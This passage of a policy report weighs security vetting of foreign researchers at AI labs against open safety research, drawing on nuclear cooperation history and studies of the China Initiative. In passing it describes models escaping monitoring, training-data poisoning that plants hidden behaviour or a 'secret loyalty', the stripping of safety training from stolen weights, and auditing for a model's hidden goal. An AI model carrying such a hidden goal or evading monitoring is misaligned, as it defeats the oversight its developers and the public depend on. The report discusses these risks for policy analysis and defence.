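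The arrangement ended for political reasons. The warhead-safety agreement lapsed in 2005, and both governments stopped authorising meetings between their weapons scientists after the Ukraine crisis began in 2014. Official cooperation with China on nuclear security has also stalled, but unofficial talks continue. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear threats, helped host a round near Beijing in July 2026 (NTI, 2026).

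### Lessons from reactor accidents

Operators of nuclear power plants share safety lessons more widely, because a power plant's faults usually reveal little about weapons. They learned to do so after accidents that earlier warnings might have prevented. In 1977 a valve stuck open at a reactor in Ohio, and the staff misread the instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but they recovered in time. No secrecy law prevented a warning to other plants, but the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who had a reactor from the same manufacturer, never received a clear one. In 1979 they made the same mistake, and part of the core melted. American power companies then set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and pass on reports of such incidents.

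After a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan published only an edited account of the inquiry, partly because he feared the full report would endanger the nuclear cooperation he was trying to restore with the United States. The full report came out in 1988.

Secrecy did more harm in the Soviet Union. An accident near Leningrad in 1975 revealed weaknesses in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, but the authorities didn't properly warn the operators of other plants. Russian weapons scientists later told Hecker and White that Chernobyl exploded in 1986 because Soviet reactor engineers had been cut off from foreign colleagues. This isolation is only part of the explanation, since some of the missing knowledge was already in the country.

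Four months after the Chernobyl explosion, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna an unusually detailed account of it. They put too much blame on the operators and too little on the reactor's design, which an international review corrected in 1992. In 1988 a member of the Soviet safety committee for Chernobyl visited Los Alamos and asked about reactor safety, and the next day he received a foot-high stack of papers to take home. In 1989 plant operators from both sides of the Cold War founded a world association to review one another's plants. They keep the detailed reviews confidential so that plant staff will be candid.

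An AI company could share accounts of its failures on similar terms. A description of how a model escaped its monitoring could help a rival check its own models.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The American and Russian governments controlled their weapons laboratories, so a few officials could decide what to share. Los Alamos could begin the physics work once Watkins approved it. A frontier model usually belongs to a private company, whose partner in a safety project may also be its competitor. The company can start without a treaty if export law allows it, but it has commercial reasons to withhold information that a government would release.

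Nuclear weapons also need a scarce material. A spy who memorises a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and a good accounting system can reveal that some is missing. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the originals in place. Running them requires powerful computers, but those are much easier to get than plutonium. Governments could risk letting nuclear scientists talk because guarding and weighing nuclear material helped prevent proliferation.

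The Americans and Russians already knew how to build bombs, which limited what either could lose by working together. At first the Russians preferred American partners to an international science centre, because they didn't want to discuss sensitive matters with third countries. A leading AI company that works with a weaker one may reveal more than it learns.

The most important difference is how easily safety work can be separated from the dangerous technology. A Russian guard could learn to count plutonium without seeing inside a warhead. Coded warhead locks are harder to separate. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan training and equipment to guard its nuclear weapons, but reportedly withheld the locks because explaining them could reveal too much about American designs.

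AI safety researchers can often share incident reports, methods for monitoring staff and tests built from public information across borders without sharing the model. But an interpretability researcher studying a frontier model has to examine its internals, which is equivalent to looking inside a warhead, and the nuclear exchanges of the 1990s never allowed that.

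## Measured effects of security measures on science

The officials who reviewed the American weapons laboratories after 1999 heard a lot about low morale but had few numbers. Economists and sociologists have since measured how scientists' work changed when governments investigated them, kept inventions secret or cut off contact with foreign colleagues. None of the studies below covers AI safety research.

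### The China Initiative in court

Most of the recent studies are about scientists in the United States with ties to China. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets for China's benefit, but its prosecutors often charged university scientists with hiding Chinese jobs or money when they applied for federal grants.

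By January 2021 the China Initiative had produced charges in 61 cases, only five of them for economic espionage, according to a former prosecutor's count cited by The Diplomat (2021). Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021) gives the Justice Department's figures for that September. Prosecutors had charged 12 people at academic institutions and convicted four, without presenting evidence of espionage or theft against any of the four. They had also brought 16 prosecutions for economic espionage or trade-secret theft and won four convictions or guilty pleas. The final number of convictions was higher because some cases were still open.

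Prosecutors indicted nearly two dozen academics, and Law360's *'Overheated'* counts more dismissals than convictions. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest in January 2021, but by then his laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a Canadian scientist at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021. A year later, according to Thomas (2022), *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down*, another judge threw out the fraud charges against Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas. An appeals court overturned Tao's remaining conviction in 2024.

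The US Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. The programme's record in universities was poor, but spying is hard to prove, so this record doesn't show that spying was rare. The FBI's director told Congress in April 2021 that the bureau had about 2,000 open economic espionage cases linked to the Chinese government. An open case is only a suspicion, so this figure doesn't show that spying was common.

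### Output and funding

In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, asked universities to look for scientists who had not disclosed foreign support. By July 2021 the publicly known cases involved 214 scientists, about 90 percent of them with links to China.

In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) followed 35,140 senior life scientists in the United States who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. They compared them with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors all came from countries other than China.

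Jia and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. The papers a scientist with Chinese co-authors published in a year collected 384 citations on average before the investigations and 147 afterwards. In the comparison group, the average fell from 114 to 48. Citations fell in both groups because newer papers have had less time to collect them, but the drop was 62 percent for scientists with Chinese co-authors and 58 percent for the others. Scientists with Chinese co-authors therefore ended up about 9 percent below where they would have been had they followed the comparison group. After adjusting for earlier productivity and other differences, the researchers estimated the loss at about 10 percent of citations and 2 percent of papers.

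The 214 known targets make up at most 0.6 percent of the 35,140, so most of the loss must have come from people who were never investigated, as far as is publicly known. A possible reason comes from interviews with 12 scientists, some of whom felt they had to choose between federal grants and working with Chinese colleagues, because any mistake in reporting a collaboration might bring intense scrutiny.

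The weakest point is that Jia and colleagues can't tell whether citations fell because the work got worse or because other scientists became less willing to cite it. The pandemic also disrupted contact with China, although the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic.

In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) matched 6,926 researchers across science and engineering who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar researchers who had worked only with people from other countries. After 2018, the researchers with Chinese co-authors received 17.5 percent less federal money a year than their counterparts. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of them were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the others.

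Many protected themselves by changing subject. Chen, for example, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Scientists who switched topics had no significant shortfall in federal funding. But switching didn't help in fields that Li and colleagues class as high-risk, such as nanotechnology and electronics. They class a field as high-risk if an unusually large share of its scientists stopped publishing, so their classification depends partly on the damage they were trying to explain. Grant records also don't show whether agencies rejected these scientists' applications or the scientists stopped applying.

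If safety researchers reacted the same way, a lab might not notice the loss. A Chinese interpretability researcher who expected trouble over access to frontier models could move to a less sensitive topic and publish as much as before.

### Fear, departures and students who never came

For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent didn't feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more, mostly because they feared legal liability for mistakes on forms.

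The survey had no comparison group, and Xie and colleagues warn that it probably exaggerates the harm. They ran it for an advocacy group founded in response to Chen's arrest, and people with strong feelings were more likely to answer. Many more people also think about leaving than actually leave.

To measure departures, researchers tracked scientists with Chinese surnames who began publishing in the United States and later gave an address abroad. SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary by a Stanford research centre, reports that departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, including a 75 percent increase after the China Initiative began. If that increase is measured from 2018, about 1,500 scientists left that year, and annual growth in departures then rose from about 7 percent to about 20 percent. On the earlier trend, roughly 1,800 would have left in 2021, about 800 fewer than did.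 The initiative's investigations may explain the difference, but China was also offering returning scientists more money and better laboratories.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024, revised May 2025) gives reason to doubt that the investigations alone were responsible. The study compared about 45,000 researchers in the United States, identified as ethnically Chinese by their names, with 228,000 similar colleagues. The ethnically Chinese researchers' output fell 8 percent relative to the others, and they were 10 percent more likely to stop publishing. But the decline began in 2016, two years before the China Initiative and the NIH investigations, and it was just as large among those with no recorded professional ties to China.

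Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility caused much of the damage. This fits the timing, but "rising tensions" covers speeches, visa rules, prosecutions and public opinion, so their estimate doesn't isolate the effect of any security measure. Their timing also differs from that of Jia and colleagues, who saw no decline in citations before 2019. The difference is perhaps because the two teams studied different people.

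Flynn and colleagues also used public CVs to study doctoral students. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enrol in an American programme, relative to the average enrolment rate. The drop was larger among graduates of top universities. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead, so a sudden improvement in Chinese universities is a less likely explanation for the drop. The sample over-represents successful researchers because people choose whether to post a CV.

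Some of the scientists who leave strengthen the country that the security measures were meant to hold back. SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* summarises a 2026 working paper on elite Chinese scientists who returned from abroad. The quality of their local collaborators' work, measured by citations, rose by about 8 percent in the year they worked together and 15 percent three years later. Returnees may have picked collaborators who were already improving, so they may not have caused all of this gain.

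### Secret patents in the Second World War

During World War II, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, then lifted the orders in bulk when the war ended. Gross (2022) used this as a natural experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, comparing companies and technologies heavily affected by the orders with those mostly unaffected.

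Companies that received many orders moved their patenting into other technologies, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting altogether for a time. The effect was strongest among companies outside the wartime research programme, which presumably had less to gain from working in secret. Gross also found that later inventors were less likely to cite patents from companies whose inventions had stayed secret for a long time, which suggests that they built on those inventions less.

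Patent counts can overstate the loss, because a company that stops patenting may still be inventing and keeping the results to itself. Officials probably also kept the most distinctly military inventions secret the longest, and civilian inventors would have had less use for those.

Gross found that the secrecy apparently kept sensitive technology out of public view, as the government intended, but companies and later inventors were still worse off because of it 15 years after the war.

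The closest parallel in safety research is a finding that officials might classify or ask a company to withhold, such as a new way to make a model attack computer networks. A researcher who expects to lose control of her results has a reason to study something else, even if nobody has restricted her yet.

### Science after 1914

During the First World War, scientists in the Allied countries lost contact with those in Germany and its partners, and after the war the Allies boycotted their former enemies' scientists. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research with others who had relied on the best research from home. Both groups experienced the war, but only the first lost their main source of new ideas.

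Those scientists became less productive relative to the others, and fewer of their new scientific terms later appeared in patents. Iaria and colleagues found that the decline was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 percent.

Scientists who read foreign work may have differed from the others in other ways, for instance by working in fields that the war disrupted more, which weakens this comparison. Still, the difference between the top 1 percent and the top 3 percent is the most useful result here for AI, because it suggests that a slightly older or weaker substitute can be much worse than the original. A researcher who has to study a downloadable model instead of a frontier one is working with such a substitute.

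### How far the results carry over

Investigations, secrecy orders and boycotts are all harsher or less predictable than routine vetting. A scientist in 2019 couldn't easily tell which old collaboration might end her career, whereas an employee under a clear control plan knows which files she may open and can ask first. Vetting would probably cause more of that scientist's fear if a company could remove people on secret government advice, or if an innocent mistake on a form could lead to prosecution.

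The evidence also comes mostly from universities, where scientists depend on federal grants and publish most of what they find. AI companies pay for their own research and keep much of it private. Flynn and colleagues cite a study of private companies by Sim and Hong (2025), which found instead that US–China tensions made highly skilled Chinese immigrants put more effort into their jobs. Frightened employees may work longer hours to prove their loyalty or protect their visas, but they may also be slower to report a mistake or criticise a project, which matters more in safety work than the number of hours.

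If 35 percent of a lab's safety researchers are foreign persons, and scrutiny cuts their output by the 8 percent that Flynn and colleagues found, a rough calculation puts the lab's loss at about 3 percent of its safety research. Barring the same people from a model would remove 35 percent of the staff who could study it. The ban would reduce research immediately, while the loss from scrutiny could grow over the years if fear of it discourages students from entering the field.

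### Evidence in favour of security measures

No public study seems to have measured how much theft vetting prevents. Deterred spies leave no record, and agencies that catch others rarely publish the details. The benefits could still be large, because the theft of one frontier model could do more harm than the loss of years of papers. CSIS accepts this reasoning in its discussion of the NIH study, suggesting that limiting China's access to American research may be desirable for national security whatever the wider harm.

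Flynn and colleagues found that after 2016, Chinese research teams cited American papers less, relative to British ones, and that the drop was largest for recent, highly cited work. This might count as a success if the aim was to slow the flow of new American ideas to China. But Chinese scientists who had relied heavily on American research published about as much as before, at least until 2019, and the measurable loss of output was among researchers in the United States.

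Screened scientists can do excellent work. The wartime staff of Los Alamos built the atomic bomb at a closed site, and British government cryptographers discovered public-key encryption years before anyone published it. But these examples don't show how much vetting hinders research, because nobody knows what the same laboratories would have achieved with the people they turned away.

### How to study the June 2026 order

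The order that barred foreign persons from two Anthropic models is an unusually clean test of how security measures affect research. It came without warning, covered only some employees and models, and ended for foreign staff in two stages, after 14 days for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5.

A good study would make several comparisons, because each removes a different rival explanation.

| Comparison | What it would measure |
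|---|---|
| Chinese citizens on visas and Chinese citizens with green cards | The ban itself, since both groups may feel unwelcome but only the visa holders lost access |
| Chinese citizens with green cards and American-born staff | Fear among people the order didn't cover |
| Work on the two banned models and work on Anthropic's other models | Lost access, apart from the general disruption of those weeks |
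| Teams with many visa holders and teams with few | The net loss after colleagues have taken over some of the work |

The team comparison matters because comparing individuals can overstate the loss. Suppose ten people each run ten experiments a week on a model, and an order bars four of them. The other six make up some of the lost work by running 12 each, so the team's total falls from 100 to 72, a loss of 28. A study that compared barred with unbarred staff would find a gap of 12 experiments per person and, multiplying by the four people barred, put the total loss at 48.

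Papers take so long to write that they would not reveal the effect of an 18-day ban. Researchers measuring that effect would need Anthropic's internal records of which experiments people started, finished or abandoned, and how long they took to trace a fault. Outside experts could rate the importance of each experiment without knowing who ran it. The baseline would have to come from the weeks before the models' public release on June 9, when staff were already working with them. Embedded evaluators such as METR's might be able to do this work if Anthropic let them publish the results.

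Other AI companies would make a poor comparison group. Mayer Brown reports that on June 26 another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models first to a small group of trusted partners, so its foreign staff had reason to wonder whether they would be next. To measure slower effects, the researchers could track job applications, resignations and changes of topic by visa status at Anthropic for a year or two.

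Even this study would measure only the order's harm to research. If a lab suffered one serious insider theft every five years, the chance of one in any given 18 days would be about 1 percent, so the record for those days would almost certainly be the same whether the ban stopped every theft or none.

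## The argument that vetting and open safety research trade off, premise by premise

Someone who believes that security must cost safety research something could argue like this:

1. Frontier models, and the methods for building them, are worth stealing.
2. People with access are a main route to theft.
3. Excluding or screening people lowers that risk appreciably.
4. Safety research needs the same people, and the exchanges between them.
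5. No other arrangement gives the same protection at a lower cost.

If all five premises are true, anyone who wants less theft has to accept less safety research. But most of the premises can be true to different degrees, so the trade-off could be small. The last premise matters most in practice, because a lab that can protect its models more cheaply by other means has no reason to turn researchers away.

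### Whether frontier models are worth stealing

*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) cites an estimate that a single large training run could cost as much as $400 million in 2024. A thief who copies the weights gets the trained model without paying for the training. Mahmood works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump.

But weights lose their value quickly. In June 2026 more than 100 cybersecurity specialists asked the government to lift its order on Anthropic's models, writing that Chinese models were "only months behind the best American models" (ABC News, *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models*, 2026). Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April that the lag was several months or more. If China would have a comparable model in six months anyway, stealing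 one gains it six months at most. A stolen training method is probably useful for longer, since it can improve later models too.

Someone who steals a model might also distrust it. *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (Lohn, 2026) calls China's incentives to steal American AI "mixed". Chinese officials have probably read the research on planting hidden triggers in models, and code that leaked from Anthropic included a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. Lohn still thinks China is actively trying to acquire American expertise, hardware and models.

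A few months can matter a great deal if the stolen model is good at breaking into computer networks, because defenders need that time to repair them. Mahmood argues that the gap has stayed steady because Chinese developers copy each American release, and that it might otherwise be far larger than seven months. A steady gap is weak evidence for this, since published papers and downloadable models would also help a follower keep up. The first premise is therefore sound for the newest models and for unpublished training methods, but much weaker for a model that is a year old.

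### Whether insiders are the main route

Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, calls insiders "the most damaging vector" in Chinese economic espionage. The Ding case supports this view.

Outsiders, however, have other routes that don't require a job at an AI company. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts to copy American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges in such distillation campaigns, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a busy customer could easily reach.

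Hacking is another route. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes researchers who considered security at frontier labs "completely inadequate" against attacks by states. Former insiders blamed a culture that put speed first. David Feith's testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, lists hacking, insiders and distillation as threats that labs should organise around, but doesn't rank them.

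Distillation copies some of a model's abilities, but not its weights or the training team's notes. It works only on models that outsiders can query. To get an unreleased model, a spy needs either an insider or a hacker. The case for worrying about staff is therefore stronger for unreleased models than for public ones such as Fable 5, which the June order nonetheless covered.

### How much exclusion lowers the risk

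Mahmood points out that Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and argues that Chinese researchers abroad have little choice but to comply. This is a better argument than any claim about loyalty for considering nationality, because a government can pressure an honest person.

Chinese officials can't easily enforce Article 7 against someone in California, though. Their leverage comes mainly from the person's family and property in China, and many American citizens have family and property there too. Article 7 also applies to Chinese citizens with green cards, whom export law doesn't treat as foreign persons. A ban that uses the export definition would therefore miss many of the people this argument is about.

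An intelligence service can also change its methods. Suppose that in a given year a lab has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights to hackers, a 4 percent chance of losing them to a foreign employee and a 2 percent chance of losing them to an American one. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody knows the true ones. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

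1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)

where *h*, *f* and *a* are the risks from hackers, foreign staff and American staff.

| What the lab does | Hackers | Foreign staff | American staff | At least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 10% | 4% | 2% | 15.3% |
| Bars foreign staff, and spies don't adapt | 10% | 0% | 2% | 11.8% |
| Bars foreign staff, and spies recruit more Americans | 10% | 0% | 4% | 13.6% |
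| Makes copying harder, which halves every risk | 5% | 2% | 1% | 7.8% |

On these figures the ban helps, but less than it first appears to, and less than a measure that also works against hackers. The ban would look better if the risk from foreign staff were higher and the risk from hackers were lower. Screening individuals would remove only part of the risk from foreign staff, because no known test is good at identifying rare spies, but it can also reduce the risk from Americans.

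### Whether safety research needs the same people

By a rough estimate, foreign persons make up between a sixth and a third of the safety researchers at American labs. A sceptic could reply that a lab can hire Americans instead, and that much safety work uses downloadable models that anyone may study. In the sceptic's favour, Anthropic repaired Fable 5's safeguards while its foreign staff were locked out.

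Replacing specialists takes time, and the people a lab turns away keep working. Just Security notes that Beijing recruits researchers through programmes such as Qiming. An interpretability researcher who loses access in San Francisco and takes a job in Shanghai brings what she remembers with her. A ban could therefore give China some of the knowledge it was meant to protect, and the American lab would also lose her work.

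Safety work sometimes also requires talking to a rival country's experts. During the Biden administration, the House voted to bar Chinese and Russian citizens from non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories. The administration objected that this would severely limit its work with those countries' experts on preventing the spread of weapons, AIP reported.

The fourth premise is therefore true of only some safety work. It holds best for interpretability on closed models and for tests of the newest ones, where few people have both the skill and the access. It hardly applies to experiments on small downloadable models.

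### Theft as a safety problem

Stealing a model's weights can cause the harm that safety researchers are trying to prevent, so security and safety aren't the separate goods that the argument assumes. Safety training is easy to undo once someone has the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who removed it from a downloadable Llama model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing. A thief could do much the same to a stolen frontier model, and the company couldn't withdraw the copy.

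A longtime critic of government secrecy, writing in War on the Rocks (2025), accepts that transparency alone can't deal with dangers such as loss of control over AI, misuse, and China reaching advanced general AI first with the help of espionage or sabotage.

Sabotage makes the connection with safety even closer. Mahmood describes experiments in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model with 13 billion weights, and warns that an agent inside a lab might give a model a "secret loyalty" to a foreign government. Such a model would be deliberately misaligned, so vetting the people who choose training data would be an alignment measure as well as a security measure.

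If that is right, the trade-off is partly between two ways of making AI safer. Vetting prevents some thefts and sabotage, while open research finds faults that nobody intended. Vetting also depends on research to detect the sabotage it misses. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the goal, and the one that could only query the model did not. A lab that keeps out a third of its interpretability researchers has fewer people who could do this work. Vetting also doesn't stop an outsider from putting malicious documents on the public internet, where a lab may unknowingly collect them for training.

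### Three positions

Before June 2026, unnamed administration officials floated **barring foreign nationals from frontier work** at AI companies. Few people have defended the idea publicly, and its best-known supporters are talking about the Energy Department's national laboratories rather than AI companies. The GATE Act, which Representative Pat Harrigan and Senator Tom Cotton put forward in August 2026, would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all 17 laboratories, including people who already have approval. Cotton said that Russian and Chinese scientists "should be nowhere near our national laboratories", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026).

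Paul Dabbar, a former Energy Department official, told a Senate committee that Chinese nationals should be banned from the laboratories by default (Han, South China Morning Post). He later became deputy secretary of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. In October 2026, Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger guardrails on AI, proposed visa restrictions and export controls (Gold 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*).

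Even the GATE Act allows waivers when the energy secretary decides the benefits of access outweigh the risks. Somebody would have to examine each person considered for a waiver, so the bill still depends on vetting. The bill is also narrower than the June order in one respect, because a German or Canadian scientist could still enter.

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, the lawyers who proposed control plans for AI labs, argue in Just Security for vetting individuals by risk. They want the government to publish a framework under which agencies decide most cases on a person's "contacts and conduct". Feith similarly wants security to address privileged access, conduct and undisclosed affiliations "while protecting civil liberties and openness".

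Mahmood probably belongs here too, despite using some of the strongest language about foreign staff. Mahmood warns of a "tremendous insider threat posed by unvetted foreign nationals" but recommends minimum security standards, attack exercises run with the NSA, and legal protection for employees who report security flaws. Foreign staff may need that protection most, because someone on a work visa who loses a job can soon lose the right to stay in the country.

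These two groups disagree mainly about the third premise, specifically whether screening works. In a letter to the Energy Department reported by The Washington Times (2026), Cotton argued that vetting Chinese visitors was insufficient because it could overwhelm the department's counterintelligence staff and couldn't identify which visitors had ties to a Communist Party with 98 million members. He has a point about detection, but a ban is even less selective, and the letter doesn't address the option of limiting what any one visitor can take.

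**One option is to keep safety research open and guard only the weights and a few methods.** Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) come close to this position in a paper on where geopolitical rivals could cooperate on technical AI safety. They judge each research area by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that shared protocols and ways of verifying what another country is doing with AI may be suitable areas for cooperation. The cybersecurity specialists who opposed the June order asked for an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks. Their request fits this position, but it concerns the government's decisions more than researchers' access.

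People who want open safety research can accept that models are worth stealing and that insiders steal. They disagree with Khawam and Schnabel on the fifth premise, because they think guarding the weights protects nearly as much as vetting people and has fewer drawbacks. Khawam and Schnabel could answer that somebody has to work with the weights, so the lab still has to decide whom to trust with them. The practical disagreement is therefore about how many safety researchers need to work with the weights, which depends on what they can do without a copy of the model.

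### Visiting the model

One way to protect a model is to let outsiders study it only at a site they can't remove it from. Other industries have tried this with source code. In 2003 Microsoft began letting governments inspect the code of Windows, and China joined that year. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, opened a centre in Banbury, England, where British staff with security clearances examined its code for flaws.

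The Banbury centre found defects, but in 2018 the board that oversaw it could give only limited assurance about Huawei's equipment, partly because the centre's staff could not confirm that the code they had studied matched the software running on British networks. Visiting AI evaluators would need similar proof that the model they tested was the one the company used or sold.

METR's teams at Anthropic and OpenAI are the nearest examples at frontier labs, although they looked mostly at internal evidence and monitoring. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes two further safeguards. A "clean room" is an isolated physical or digital environment for analysing sensitive information. A "clean team" consists of people who may see confidential information but have no part in their own organisation's competitive decisions, so a rival company could contribute an expert without its own product managers learning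 what the expert saw.

A visitor still can't compare two companies' models side by side, and other researchers can't repeat her experiment unless the company invites them too. Better security also doesn't remove a foreign visitor's need for a licence, because just seeing controlled technology can count as a release.

A government can admit foreigners to such facilities, as the US Census Bureau does. Outside researchers may analyse confidential census records in secure centres after they pass a background check and swear a lifelong oath of secrecy, and officials review their results before release. Non-citizens can qualify if they have lived in the country for three of the past five years. Jun could probably meet that requirement, but a British evaluator visiting for a month could not.

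### Sending the experiment instead of the person

A lab could also run an outside researcher's experiment on its own servers. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded project based at Northeastern University, already does this for large downloadable models. A researcher writes code to read or change a model's activations and sends it to the project's computers, which run it and return the result. The leading companies aren't known to offer outsiders similar access to the internals of their best closed models.

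The main risk, as with other access to a model's internals, is that the results reveal too much. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, using only the public interface. A lab would have to limit how much data its tool returns. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and each experiment may return ten megabytes, a thief would need 100,000 experiments to extract that much data. This limit would do little to protect a short secret, such as the number of layers.

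This arrangement is probably the best challenge to the fifth premise for interpretability research. It allows many experiments that would otherwise require white-box access, and the company can give a foreign researcher scores alone when the underlying data might be export-controlled. But the researcher can run only the experiments the tool supports. If a result surprises her, she may have to wait for the company to add a feature before she can investigate it. The company also chooses who gets an account.

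### Models built for study

Some organisations publish models mainly so that researchers can study them. EleutherAI, a non-profit, released 16 models called Pythia in 2023, each saved at 154 points during training, so that anyone can trace how a behaviour develops. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models along with their training data and code. A student in Tehran or Shanghai can learn more about how these models developed their behaviour than most outside evaluators can learn about how Claude developed its own.

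The open models are much weaker than frontier models. A stronger model would be more useful, but once its developer published it, anyone could permanently remove its safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that companies disagree about this risk. Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed frontier models, while NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face favour open ones.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests a compromise for models that are too dangerous to publish but useful to science: let only credentialed researchers download them. But a model reserved for approved researchers probably wouldn't legally count as published. If BIS controlled its weights, a Chinese researcher with excellent credentials could need a licence that she wouldn't have needed for an open release.

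A credentialed researcher could also leak her copy, and a contract would do little to stop whoever received it. *Beyond the Binary* mentions reports that people used Meta's models for military purposes although the licence forbade it. It also raises the question of whether some models will become too dangerous for any level of openness, in which case most of the world would have no access to them.

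### Delaying the paper

Delayed publication restricts findings instead of people. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In 2025 it began a trial in which, within a week of reporting a flaw, it publicly names the affected product without explaining the problem. An AI safety team could do the same with a new way around a model's safeguards, so other developers would at least know to look for one.

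The delay applies to researchers of every nationality, which makes it fairer than a ban. But nobody outside can check the finding or build on it during those 90 days, which are half of a six-month lead. Long delays on ordinary safety results would therefore lose valuable time. Delay also helps only after someone has made a discovery, and it doesn't give Jun or an outside academic the access they need to make one.

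### A standing exemption

There seems to be no detailed public proposal to exempt AI safety research from export controls, but cybersecurity provides a precedent. In 2013 the United States and about 40 other countries agreed to control technology for "intrusion software". Security researchers objected that BIS's draft rule would require a licence to report a flaw to a company abroad. The countries changed the wording in 2017. In 2021 BIS adopted an exclusion, with no nationality test, for technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack.

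A similar rule for AI could cover technology that people share to find, explain or fix a model's harmful behaviour, provided the model stays on the developer's servers and the developer logs the work. It would let Jun examine training code after a worrying test result without waiting two months for a licence. It would not give him access to classified tests, and the State Department would need its own version for weapons information under the ITAR.

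The hard part of exempting safety research is defining it. Reporting a software flaw is a fairly specific act, but someone who measures how well a model writes attack code may be trying to prevent attacks or to build a model that is better at them. A narrow exemption would leave out exploratory interpretability work, where the researcher doesn't yet know what fault she will find, while a broad one would let a company relabel ordinary development as safety work.

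Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed a different kind of protection, which they called a safe harbour. AI companies would promise not to sue outside researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. This would help academics who are afraid of breaking a company's terms of service, but it would not change export law or give anyone access to a model's internals.

An exemption for allied evaluators would be easier to define, because it could name the organisations. Since September 2024 a State Department rule has let approved organisations in Australia, Britain and the United States exchange military technology without individual licences, except for items on an exclusion list. The government could write a similar rule for official AI testing bodies. The UK AI Security Institute could then continue its tests under an order like the one in June, although the rule would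 have to specify whether the institute's foreign staff could take part. Testers from countries outside the arrangement and independent academics in Britain would still need licences.

Neither kind of exemption would require a company to give anyone access, so neither would have got the British institute into the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1.
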